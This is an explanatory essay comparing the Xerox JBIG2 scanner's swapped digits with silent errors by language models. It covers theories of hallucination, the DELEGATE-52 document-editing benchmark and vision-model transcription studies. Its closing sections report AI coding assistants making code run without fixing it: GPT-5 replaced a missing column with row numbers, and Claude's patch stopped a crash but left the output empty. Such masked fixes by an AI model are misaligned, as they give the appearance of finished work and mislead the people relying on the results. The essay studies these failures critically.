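The JBIG2 standard supports him on this. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019), the current edition, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also publishes as T.88, does not define a standard encoder. The encoder has to decide whether two shapes are "essentially the same or essentially different". Under the standard, manufacturers are expected to compete on the quality of their encoders.

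The 2004 amendment added guidance on encoding, but according to ITU's summary it still aimed to permit competition in the choice of method. The amendment made lossy encoding mandatory for a compliant encoder and lossless encoding optional. The current edition keeps chapters on encoding but labels them "informative", so they are advice rather than requirements.

JBIG2's rules cover a file's structure, not whether its image matches the scanned page. A file in which every 6 has become an 8 can therefore comply fully with the standard, and validation software will not find the error.

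Kriesel is right about where the fault lay, though the format's designers knew this kind of fault was possible. The standard describes reusing shapes as a natural way to compress text with some loss, and it identifies substitution errors as the hazard. It recommends measuring the difference between shapes carefully and suggests refinement coding to correct any pixels that change a character's meaning. Ye and Cosman were measuring such errors in 2003, ten years before Kriesel scanned his floor plan.

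The exact fault in the Xerox encoder is less clear. Kriesel blames a wrong parameter setting, but he also writes that Xerox seems to have left out the correction step. Either an overly loose threshold or a missing correction step could produce the same errors, and he could not inspect the source code to tell which had occurred.

### What open-source encoders do now

Langley's open-source encoder, jbig2enc, still offers substitution, but the user has to switch it on. It uses Leptonica to group the characters, and Leptonica's stated aim is never to put two different characters in the same group, even if this means storing some characters more than once.

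One of Leptonica's methods scores the overlap between two shapes. It squares the number of pixels that are black in both, then divides by the product of their black-pixel counts. Identical shapes score 1. On the small grid, the 6 has 16 black pixels, the 8 has 17 and they share 15:

15² / (16 × 17) = 225 / 272 ≈ 0.83

For scanned text, the minimum score suggested in Leptonica is 0.80 to 0.85. The 6 and the 8 would match at the lower end of this range but not at the upper end. A separate correction raises the minimum for characters with a lot of black, which could prevent the match even at the lower end. The manual page for Debian's *jbig2enc* lists a stricter default of 0.92. For text that comes directly from a computer, a minimum as high as 0.95 adds few extra shapes, according to Leptonica, because the copies of each character are nearly identical. Noise makes scanned copies vary more,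 so a lower minimum is attractive for scans.

Soft matching, which relies on refinement coding, has not become an easy replacement. jbig2enc's project page, *JBIG2 Encoder*, warns that refinement coding makes Adobe Acrobat crash, though its developers do not know whether the fault is in jbig2enc or Acrobat. A newer encoder, jbig2enc-rust, has dropped its refinement method because it usually made files larger.

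OCRmyPDF, a program that adds searchable text to scanned PDFs, used to offer lossy JBIG2 as an option. Its developers removed the option in version 17, citing the risk of wrong characters. The current guide, *Installing the JBIG2 encoder*, gives confusion between 6 and 8 as its example of this risk and says the program now uses only lossless JBIG2. If a user still asks for the lossy mode, the program ignores the request and displays a warning.

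In Langley's test, lossless coding without a dictionary took about 38 kilobytes per page, compared with 12 for substitution. For most archives, the extra 26 kilobytes per page are worth using to be sure that compression has not changed a digit.

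## The comparison between the copier and language models

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), used the Xerox scanners to explain why systems like ChatGPT state falsehoods. The *New Yorker* published it in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The day after the essay appeared, The Death of the Copier (2023), a blog for the copier trade, repeated the comparison. Both pieces were about language models in general, not code.

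### Chiang's argument

Chiang argues that the Xerox copier caused trouble because the numbers in its copies were readable but wrong. If it had produced blurry pages, everyone would have known not to rely on them. He does not object to a copier using lossy compression.

Chiang then asks the reader to imagine losing access to the internet forever and wanting to keep all its text on a private server that has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression can't shrink text that far, so the copy would have to store statistical regularities instead of the words. Nobody could look up an exact quotation in it, but a program could use it to answer questions with the gist of the original text. Chiang thinks ChatGPT, which he calls a blurry JPEG of the web, is much like this copy.

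ChatGPT's answers do not look degraded in the way a blurred photograph does. Chiang explains that the software always presents its approximation as grammatical text, which hides what has been lost. He therefore regards hallucinations as compression artefacts. As with the wrong room areas, a reader can find them only by comparing them with an original, which here means the web or the reader's own knowledge. He adds that if an algorithm discards 99% of a text, we should expect it to make up much of what it rebuilds.

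The scanner fits Chiang's argument better than the JPEG in his title does, because JBIG2 substitution fills a gap with a complete shape, much as he thinks ChatGPT fills gaps with complete sentences.

Chiang also considers whether good compression might require understanding. The best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not learned those rules. It got nearly all two-digit sums right but only about 10% of five-digit ones, apparently because it did not carry the 1. Chiang concludes that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic, which was accurate for GPT-3 but does not describe current models. By his reasoning, a model that has learned the rules loses nothing by discarding the examples, so the analogy should fit some subjects much better than others.

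He also wrote that the analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce text as good as the text they learned from. Saving a JPEG again and again makes it worse, so if the analogy holds, training new models on the output of old ones should make them worse too. Developers now train models on other models' output. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, experimented on one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which its developer had trained on a larger model's answers.

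This weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because developers can filter the output before training on it, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests. Even so, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists "model collapse", in which AI-generated mistakes pollute later training data, as a possible danger.

### Frozen concentrate and simulators

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (Computational Complexity, 2023) that the analogy used the wrong kind of compression. Lossy compression tries to recreate one original, but Fortnow argues that ChatGPT does not have to, because there are many good ways to write a Wikipedia article and the existing one is in effect a random pick from them. He compares training, which removes the randomness, to making orange juice concentrate, which removes the water. Generating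 text then adds fresh randomness to produce something of the same kind.

Fortnow puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a text x exactly. A program p could instead describe a set of m texts that includes x. Picking x out of the set then takes another log₂ m bits, and in the ideal case

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

Suppose an article has ten sentences, each with two equally good wordings. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible articles, and ten bits identify the published one. A generator can discard those bits, choose each wording at random and still produce a good article.

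This works for wording but not for facts. If the article gives a birthday, identifying the date takes about 8.5 more bits, and a generator that picks a date at random will nearly always be wrong. An ideal program would keep the date, because an article with the wrong date is not in the set of good articles. But Fortnow notes that no algorithm can find the ideal program in general, so real systems will sometimes make mistakes. His account explains why new wording is harmless, but it still allows for the same false facts as Chiang's does. One of his readers defended Chiang on similar grounds, arguing that the "original picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the training data, not the exact text.

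Fortnow's version suits code better. Many different programs calculate an average correctly, and it rarely matters which of them a model writes. An error is a program outside the set of correct ones, and there may be no original to compare it with. Definitions of hallucination based on fidelity to a source therefore fit code poorly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement in the body of documents the training data come from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct program that nobody had written before would likewise be a hallucination.

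Domenic Denicola, a programmer, rejected Chiang's analogy outright on his blog and offered another, which he credits to the article "Simulators" by the writer Janus. In this analogy, a language model is a simulator, and users talk to the characters it simulates. ChatGPT is a model that OpenAI tuned to simulate one character, a bland and long-winded assistant. Denicola thinks describing a system by its training objective is a mistake, like saying that people in conversation are only moving their muscles in ways that maximise their number of offspring.

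He reports, for example, that the default assistant can fail simple word problems but get them right when the user asks it to simulate a college algebra teacher. If so, at least some wrong answers come from a failure to use stored information rather than from its loss. The copier is different, because once the encoder has replaced a 6, no instruction to the decoder can bring it back.

Denicola gives no figures for this, and a simulated expert could still be wrong if his account is correct. A good imitation of an expert's manner might even make a false statement harder to notice.

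### How far compression explains false statements

A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text. If the model gives the next word a probability p, the program can record that word in about log₂(1/p) bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pre-training minimises the average of −log p over the training texts, as Kalai and colleagues set out, so a model that gets better at this task also gets better at compressing text.

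But compressing text with a language model is lossless. The decoder recovers the text using both the model and recorded bits that correct the model's wrong predictions. A chatbot answering from memory has only the model. JBIG2's two methods differ in much the same way. Soft pattern matching stores a shape with its corrections, while pattern matching and substitution stores only the shape.

Some loss is therefore certain, but that does not explain why it should lead to confident falsehoods. A model with too little memory might just as well forget things or sound unsure. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) addresses this question and provides the best support for Chiang's comparison.

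In their theory, a system has to separate known facts from a far larger number of plausible false statements by giving each statement a confidence score from 0 to 1. The facts are random, like phone numbers, so the system cannot infer them. Guo and Li use a standard logarithmic penalty for wrong scores and work out what the best possible system does when memory is short. It gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero, but a fraction q of them get the same high score as the facts. The memory this takes is

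log₂(1/q) bits per fact

With five bits per fact, q is 1/32. If there are 1,000 facts among a million plausible statements, about 31,000 false statements will be indistinguishable from the facts. Ten bits per fact would cut that to just under 1,000. Raising the score required to accept a statement does not help, because a threshold that excludes these false statements also excludes every fact.

Guo and Li then trained small neural networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks scored some strings that were not on the list as high as those that were. One network came within about 12% of the theoretical minimum memory for its error rates. An existing language model, which Guo and Li fine-tuned on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real book numbers, came within 14 to 22%. So when memory is short, the mistake that uses the least memory can be a clear but wrong answer, as it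 was in the scanner. The result covers only facts with no pattern, and only recognising statements, not writing them.

Wang and colleagues separate facts that a model never saw from facts that it saw but stored too coarsely. Suppose there are N questions with K possible answers each, and a model sees the answers to M of them and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

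The first term covers the questions whose answers the model saw, where δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate when each answer gets B/M bits. The second covers the questions it can only guess at. With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes about 3.3 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 answers. The table gives the theoretical minimum error rates for 5,000 questions and 160 bits, assuming the model spreads its memory over everything it has seen.

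| Answers seen in training | Error rate on those questions | Error rate on all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more answers, it gets more of those same questions wrong, even though its overall score improves slightly. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of decline when they trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on growing numbers of made-up facts. Giving it more adjustable weights delayed the decline. They also found that the DeepSeek model began to get rephrased questions wrong before direct ones.

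Even so, they deny that compression fully explains hallucination. *Do You Remember?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that all hallucination comes from lossy compression followed by decompression, and that fact-checking and training on human feedback therefore treat only the symptoms.

Some false statements by language models involve no loss of stored information, so the comparison with the copier does not fit every error. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so the model did not have to recall it. They attribute such mistakes partly to the way the software splits words into tokens, and report that a related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the answer right by spelling the word out. Shao describes another case, in which Google's AI Overview reproduced an April Fool's story about microscopic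 bees powering computers well enough, but presented it as fact.

Nor do Kalai and colleagues need a memory limit to derive their result about facts that appear only once in the training data. It applies to any training algorithm, however much the resulting model can store. Their reasoning is that a system that writes only valid text could also be used to judge whether a text is valid, so writing is at least as hard as judging. In simplified form,

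writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ (unrelated to the δ above) measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies. For a birthday missing from the training data, a judge can do little better than guess at random, so its error rate is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, the model will almost always write a wrong date. A model can avoid this by making δ large, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pre-training reduces δ.

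Post-training could teach a model to express uncertainty, but the usual benchmarks discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which grades patches by running tests. If a model's guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost one point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. The same stored knowledge can therefore lead to a false statement or an "I don't know", depending on how developers score the model's answers.

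### The warning without the theory

Chiang's warning holds even if his theory is wrong, because it requires only that some wrong outputs look like correct ones and that the reader lacks the information to tell them apart. A model that guesses like a student in an exam, or that simulates an expert, would produce such outputs just as well as one with a lossy memory.

Programmers have described silent errors in AI-generated code that can be understood without a theory of compression. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits recalls one. A program called Vendetect had crashed with an error message, and a developer asked Anthropic's Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complex function and submitted a patch. The engineer, who had written that function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The patch stopped the crash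 but left the program's output empty, which anyone who checked only for the crash would have missed.

In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) discusses an error more like a swapped digit. A language model moving code from one file to another changed the word "break" to "continue". Inside a loop, "break" ends the loop and "continue" skips to its next round. Both are valid commands there, so the new word was as well formed as the old one, like the false 8 in Kriesel's example. Moved code also has an original, as a scanned page does, so comparing the two versions would have exposed the change.

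The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Guo and Li recommend letting a model look facts up, which should help if the problem is limited memory. Kalai and colleagues agree that searching reduces hallucinations, but they point out that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" still reward guessing when the search fails. Neither looking facts up nor changing how tests are scored would have prevented a model from changing a word that was already in its input.

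Shao suggests that an authoritative tone may lead people to trust fluent errors, but calls this speculative and says it needs testing.

### Voss's essays and the login log

Voss applies the comparison to software and automated office work in two essays. She does not claim to be the first, and other writers may have done so before her.

*Shallow Errors* argues that JBIG2 and a language model both optimise for plausibility and that neither can check meaning. The first claim is wrong about JBIG2, because its encoder is designed to make a small file and has no measure of how plausible the page looks. The symbols it substitutes look right because it copies them from the same page.

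The essay proposes assertions as the remedy, which state the expected result in a test. According to the essay, shallow errors, its term for errors that pass inspection, have no such tooling. But one of its examples is a rounding mistake in financial software, which an assertion can catch.

Voss's second essay, *Waved Through*, is more careful than her first. It argues that compression removed redundancy from the page and so removed the means of noticing a mistake. Double-entry bookkeeping, by contrast, records every amount twice, so if a clerk turns 14,382 into 14,832 in one place, the books no longer balance. Voss thinks language models do much the same thing as compression, because they write whatever is most likely to come next. In her view, this is the output that looks least like an error, and people with limited attention have to check it.

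However, the most probable continuation is often correct, so the argument applies only to the errors that remain. To test how many there were, Voss asked ten routine questions about a public log of 655,146 lines recording attempts to log in to a server. The questions included how many logins had failed and which day was worst. She answered them with a short script that used the standard text-processing tools awk and grep. She also gave a slice of the log to a language model without tools, and the full log to an agent that could run commands.

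On the slice, the model's answers revealed two mistakes in Voss's script, though she had expected to catch the model inventing numbers. When asked which address had the most failed logins, the model gave two addresses tied at 35 each. Her script had printed only the first line of its results, which omitted the second address. The model also counted 29 distinct usernames where the script had counted 28, because the script had missed a name that began with a space.

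Voss writes that the model got every figure right, but she later mentions that one run in five gave 28 usernames. That was a silent error, and it matched the mistake in her script, so comparing only that run with the script would not have revealed either error.

On the full log, she ran the agent three times with the same questions.

| Run | Distinct usernames | Busiest day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, first run | 1,719 | 3 January, counting lines |
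| Agent, second run | 1,720 | 3 January, counting lines |
| Agent, third run | 1,721 | 4 January, counting attempts |
| Script, every run | 1,720 | 3 January, counting lines |

The two dates result from different definitions. Some lines in the log record that a message was repeated six times, and each can be counted as one line or as six attempts. Voss explains the username totals similarly, by how each run treated an empty name that appears 13 times. But including or omitting one name can change a count of distinct names only by one, which explains two of the three totals. Some other choice must also have differed, and without knowing what it was, it is hard to accept her view that all three totals were correct under their own definitions.

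She concludes that the model answers a slightly different question each time. It states its definition along with the answer, but a person who sees only one answer can't tell that another run would have used a different definition. This is a problem for automated work, where someone may compare this month's total with last month's. She had set out to demonstrate a different problem, a wrong figure that looks right. Kalai and colleagues exclude answers to ambiguous questions from their definition of error, because nobody can judge them without knowing what the person asking meant.

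Voss prefers the script because its definition is visible and it gives the same answer every time. Despite these advantages, she did not notice the mistakes in the script, which she had written herself, until the model gave a different answer. One of Kriesel's scanners also gave the same wrong result every time.

The test was also small, with one log, ten questions and eight model runs, and Voss does not name the model. The test gives little support to her claim that a model's mistakes are optimised to escape notice, but it does support her practical advice to use a model for open questions and pass its answers through a repeatable tool before anyone acts on them, provided that someone also checks the tool.

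### Retellings of the Xerox case

Some details of the story have changed in retellings. In *Shallow Errors*, Voss writes that a 7 became an 8. Kriesel documents sixes turning into eights, but no 7 turning into an 8. That swap would also be much less likely, because on the small grid used earlier to compare digits, a plain 7 differs from the 8 in 16 of 35 pixels, while the 6 differs in only 3. *Waved Through* gives the correct digits.

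That essay makes a more serious mistake about the consequences. It lists the structural calculation for a bridge and doses of medicine among the reported cases, but Kriesel's page gives bridges and medicine as examples of what could go wrong. The first essay likewise presents years of corrupted medical and tax records as fact, although nobody has shown how many such records contained a wrong digit.

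Chiang dates Xerox's patch to 2014, but the first patches came out on 22 August 2013. He also says the fault was in photocopying, when it was in scanning. HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* made the same mistake at first and then corrected it. The correction introduced another error by repeating Xerox's short-lived assurance that users would have to change two settings to reproduce the fault.

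None of these slips affects Chiang's argument, which depends only on the room areas, and he gives those correctly. The exaggerated harms matter more to Voss's argument, because she uses the case to show how much damage an unnoticed error can do.

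## Documents altered while a model edits or transcribes them

When a language model edits or transcribes a document, most of the original's content should come out unchanged. Newly written code usually has no such original, so editing and transcription are the closest AI counterparts to the Xerox scanner. If an accountant asks a model to split a ledger into one file per expense category, every amount should appear unchanged in the new files, just as every room area should have appeared unchanged in the scan of Kriesel's floor plan.

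In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how well models preserve a document's content over long chains of edits. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. VentureBeat reports that after 20 edits the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The average for all 19 models was 50%.

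### Edits that can be undone

Checking thousands of edits by hand would take experts in all 52 fields. The researchers avoided this by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. For the ledger, the first instruction is to split it by category and the second is to merge the files back into one. If s is the original document and M is the model, then

t = M(s, first instruction)

ŝ = M(t, second instruction)

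score = similarity of s and ŝ

A perfect model would return the original and score 100%. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so the model has no record of the edit it is reversing. Ten round trips, each an edit and its reversal, make a chain of 20 edits. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives other files on related subjects that it should ignore.

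An ordinary text comparison would penalise harmless changes in spacing but barely penalise a wrong amount. The researchers therefore wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares those. To test each program, they deleted K of a document's N blocks and required the score to fall to 1 − K/N or lower. They also tried GPT 5.4 as a judge of similarity. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, but the correlation fell to 0.47 when the two documents were about the same length. A model may therefore be a poor check on another model's edits when nothing obvious is missing.

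The method cannot show whether an error arose in the original edit or in its reversal. It can also overrate a model that carries out only part of an instruction, because a smaller change is easier to reverse. In a sample of about 12,400 steps, GPT 5.4 classified roughly one in six as partial.

### What the 25% average means

When models edited documents repeatedly, individual documents tended to stay almost intact for several rounds and then lose a large part of their score at once. The researchers call a fall of ten points or more in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures caused at least 80% of the total loss. The average scores fell more gradually. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits, 79.4% after ten and 71.5% after 20, and in a longer test it fell to 58.7% after 100.

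The last column of this table divides the average loss from critical failures by the share of runs that had one.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits | Average loss from critical failures, all runs | Loss per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 points | about 50 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 49.7% | 26.6 points | about 54 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 points | about 48 points |

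These losses are the sum of every fall in a run's score, without subtracting later recoveries, so they slightly exceed the net damage. For Gemini, smaller falls account for only about three points per run. An average of 25% is therefore a poor guide to a typical document, since many had little damage and others lost about half their score.

The figure describes the end of a chain of edits that nobody reviewed, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the facts in a document will be wrong after one edit. The score can also fall because entries are out of order or the structure has changed. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and gives a range of roughly 19 to 34% for strong models. A document can also score high and still contain a serious error. If a ledger has 100 entries and one amount is wrong,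 it will lose only about a point, even if somebody is about to pay that amount.

Whether the damage is silent depends partly on whether content is missing or altered. The researchers estimated the share of each by counting the parts of each document before and after a round trip. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 75%, they attribute five points of the loss to the missing entries and the other 20 to corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for the weakest models but 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The method probably undercounts deletion, since a model that drops one entry and duplicates another leaves the count unchanged. But corruption was also more common than deletion among the failures that the researchers labelled by type, which included invented content, arithmetic errors and duplicated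 entries.

The benchmark uses software to measure damage and does not test how often a person would notice it, so it does not support VentureBeat's headline, which calls the errors "nearly impossible to catch". An owner who knows the ledger might well notice if half of it were ruined, but a single altered amount would be harder to find because, like a false 8 on a scan, it would look plausible.

### Longer documents, more varied work

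The amount of damage depended heavily on the documents and the task. In a separate experiment covering five fields, the researchers gave GPT 5.4 shorter and longer versions of the same documents.

| Length of document | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

A short trial can therefore be misleading about how a model will do over a long project. The harm from irrelevant files also grew with the number of edits. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

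GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the document when it repeated a single kind of edit for ten round trips, but only 67% when it rotated through several kinds. Someone who uses a model for one monthly task may therefore see far less damage than the headline figure.

Python was the only field in which most models scored at least 98%, the researchers' threshold for delegating the work, and Microsoft says the average loss there is under 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the threshold in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did badly on fiction, recipes and earning statements. The researchers suggest that models do better in fields where developers can reward verifiable answers during training.

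In single round trips, GPT 5.2 preserved documents with repeated patterns better than ordinary prose, and did slightly better than average on documents with many numbers. But the group of fields that includes accounting averaged 91.5%, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering.

### Why tools did not help

All four models tested did worse when they edited documents with tools than without them, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT 4.1's from 49.5% to 40.4%. Tools should have reduced the damage, because a model without them has to write out a whole document to change part of it and can make a mistake in anything it rewrites. With tools, it can run a program that sorts a list, for example, without retyping the entries.

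The tools let a model read, write and delete files and run Python. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that models could not reliably write a correct program for every kind of document. When they failed, they went back to reading and rewriting whole files. He recommends tools made for a particular format, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

The experiment gives little idea of how a well-designed commercial system would perform. Its setup required a model to write something before finishing, but not to compare the result with the original. Microsoft argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no figures.

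### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for models newer than those in the original test. The 25% figure is probably too high for the best current models, given how fast scores were rising. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%. Laban expected models to reach the top of the scale soon if scores kept rising at that rate.

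Other tests include newer models but don't measure long chains of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 gets a perfect score for preserving text on NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, but the test has only 18 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ranks second out of 200 for editing overall. A test on which an old model does so well cannot show how much newer ones have improved on long chains of edits.

Agents still have problems on two benchmarks with harder tasks. *WordEval* (2026), published in November, tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word files. Many struggled with single operations, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several edits in one document. In *DocOps* (2026), agents did substantially worse on longer tasks and on tasks that required them to preserve a document's structure.

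### Transcriptions that correct the page

Conventional text-recognition software works mainly from the shapes of characters. Vision-language models, which are language models that accept images, also use learned patterns of which words are likely, so they may replace the word on the page with a more likely one.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* by making 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean and altering about 5% of the characters. In English, "standard" might become "sdanartd", with its inner letters shuffled, or "stsndord", with lookalike letters. The pages were fully legible, so a faithful transcription would reproduce the altered characters. Fifteen systems transcribed the pages without instructions on how to treat mistakes.

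The table gives results for the shuffled English words. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| System | Shuffled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the normal word | Share of all shuffled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (conventional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | about 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | about 2.8% |
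| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | about 4.8% |

The percentages in the third column must be shares of the errors, not of all the altered words as Lee and colleagues describe them, because their categories leave out words that a system copied correctly. Rewriting was therefore much rarer than their discussion suggests. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, restored none of the shuffled words, so rewriting isn't inevitable in such models.

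The alterations also increased errors on the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, got 0.4% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with shuffled words.

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in this model's internal representations while asking it to read one highlighted word at a time. It restored the correct spelling of 20 of 409 words with shuffled letters. Nineteen of those 20 were in the quarter of the sample whose representations differed least from those of the correctly spelled words. The model never restored a word of random letters. This pattern loosely resembles the matching threshold in JBIG2, though the finding rests on a single model.

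Sometimes the model answered with a prominent word from elsewhere in the document. It read a highlighted "health" as "keto" on a page about an audiobook on the keto diet, and "coverage" as "robocalls" in a news article about robocalls. The false digits on Kriesel's scans also came from another part of the same page.

Telling the models to copy everything exactly, without correcting it, reduced the extra errors caused by shuffled words by about half in Qwen3-VL-4B and by 30% in a related model. But it made both models less accurate on clean pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

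The experiment altered only words containing no digits or symbols, so it did not measure how often a vision model turns a 6 into an 8. The nearest evidence comes from 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD. Models that read the codes straight from the page had a median score of 68.6% on a measure that combines missed and wrongly reported codes. Systems that transcribed the page first and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.5%. The comparison favours the second group because it used a much larger model to pick out the codes. The score also does not distinguish a wrong character from a missing code.

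### Names in the Uruguayan archive

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested text-recognition systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use such records to identify victims. Because the archive is sensitive, the team used only models that could run on its own computers.

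The vision models did much better than the conventional systems on character error rate, the usual measure. The best, Qwen 3.6, had a median rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best conventional system. But some of the vision models' errors changed the meaning of a page. The models replaced people's names with other names and one country with another, usually where the original was clearly legible. They also added names to lists.

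Such substitutions barely change the character error rate. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a six-letter name with another adds at most 0.3 percentage points. A conventional system that misread 40 scattered letters on the same page would have an error rate of 2%, but a reader would see at once that the text was unreliable. Gardella and colleagues give examples of substitutions but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

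Models that accepted free-form instructions were told to preserve the spelling, mark unreadable passages and not invent missing text. Several still invented words for an unreadable passage, and the words differed between models. They also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. "Avejas" is one letter away from both *abejas* (bees) and *ovejas* (sheep), so a corrected transcription would hide a choice that a historian might want to make.

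Models also tend to guess at text when the original is damaged. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur and other damage. Training can reduce this kind of guessing. A model that the researchers developed avoided invented text about 28 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did, with no significant loss on standard tasks.

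### Comparing the result with the original

As with the scanner errors, anyone who still has the original can find these errors by comparing it with the new version. Organisations that destroy their paper documents after scanning can no longer do this, and neither can someone who lets an agent overwrite the only copy of a file.

Comparing a document with its original is less useful after an edit than after a scan, because every changed digit on a scan is an error, while a list of an edit's differences mixes intended changes with damage. A user can instead check what should have stayed the same. For example, splitting a ledger by category should not change the number of entries or the sum of the amounts. Checking both would catch many of the failures in DELEGATE-52, though not a pair of entries that had exchanged dates. Checking after each edit also stops later edits from building on a damaged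 file.

To check a transcription, somebody has to read the page again, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining conventional and vision-based systems, which seem to fail in different places, but they have not tested the combination. Keeping the page images lets a historian check a name they doubt, but a historian who searches the archive for a person whose name the model has replaced will not find the page.

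## Code that runs on the wrong data: the missing column test

Programmers often check new code first by running it. A language model can make code pass this check by changing what it calculates. Jamie Twiss reported an example in January 2026 in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a guest article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Twiss is chief executive of Carrington Labs, which supplies risk models to lenders. His team runs AI-generated code in a test environment without human involvement, so they can find a fault much more easily if it causes a crash.

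hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), a summary of the article, reports his wider claim that the main models stopped improving during 2025 and have recently seemed to get worse. He says obvious failures have given way to code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

### The faulty line and its repair

Twiss wrote a short program using pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

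```
df = pd.read_csv('data.csv')
df['new_column'] = df['index_value'] + 1
```

The first line reads a file into a table called `df`. The second should take each number in the column `index_value`, add 1 and store the result in a new column. But the file has no such column, so Python stops with an error message that names the missing column. This is a loud error, and anyone who reads the message knows where to look.

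Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, ten times each. He asked them to fix the error and return only the completed code. Because no change to the code could supply the missing data, he thought the best answer was a refusal or code that would help him find the problem.

GPT-5 instead replaced the missing column with something that did exist:

```
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1
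```

In pandas, `df.index` holds the row labels, which for a file read this way are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the missing column should have held a price index with the values 104, 98 and 101. The two versions of the line would then calculate the following:

| Row | Intended result | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 104 + 1 = 105 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second | 98 + 1 = 99 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Third | 101 + 1 = 102 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

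The new column has the right name and a number in every row, so any later step that uses it will also run. The repair replaced a visible error with a silent one, as Claude's patch for Vendetect did when it stopped the crash but left the output empty.

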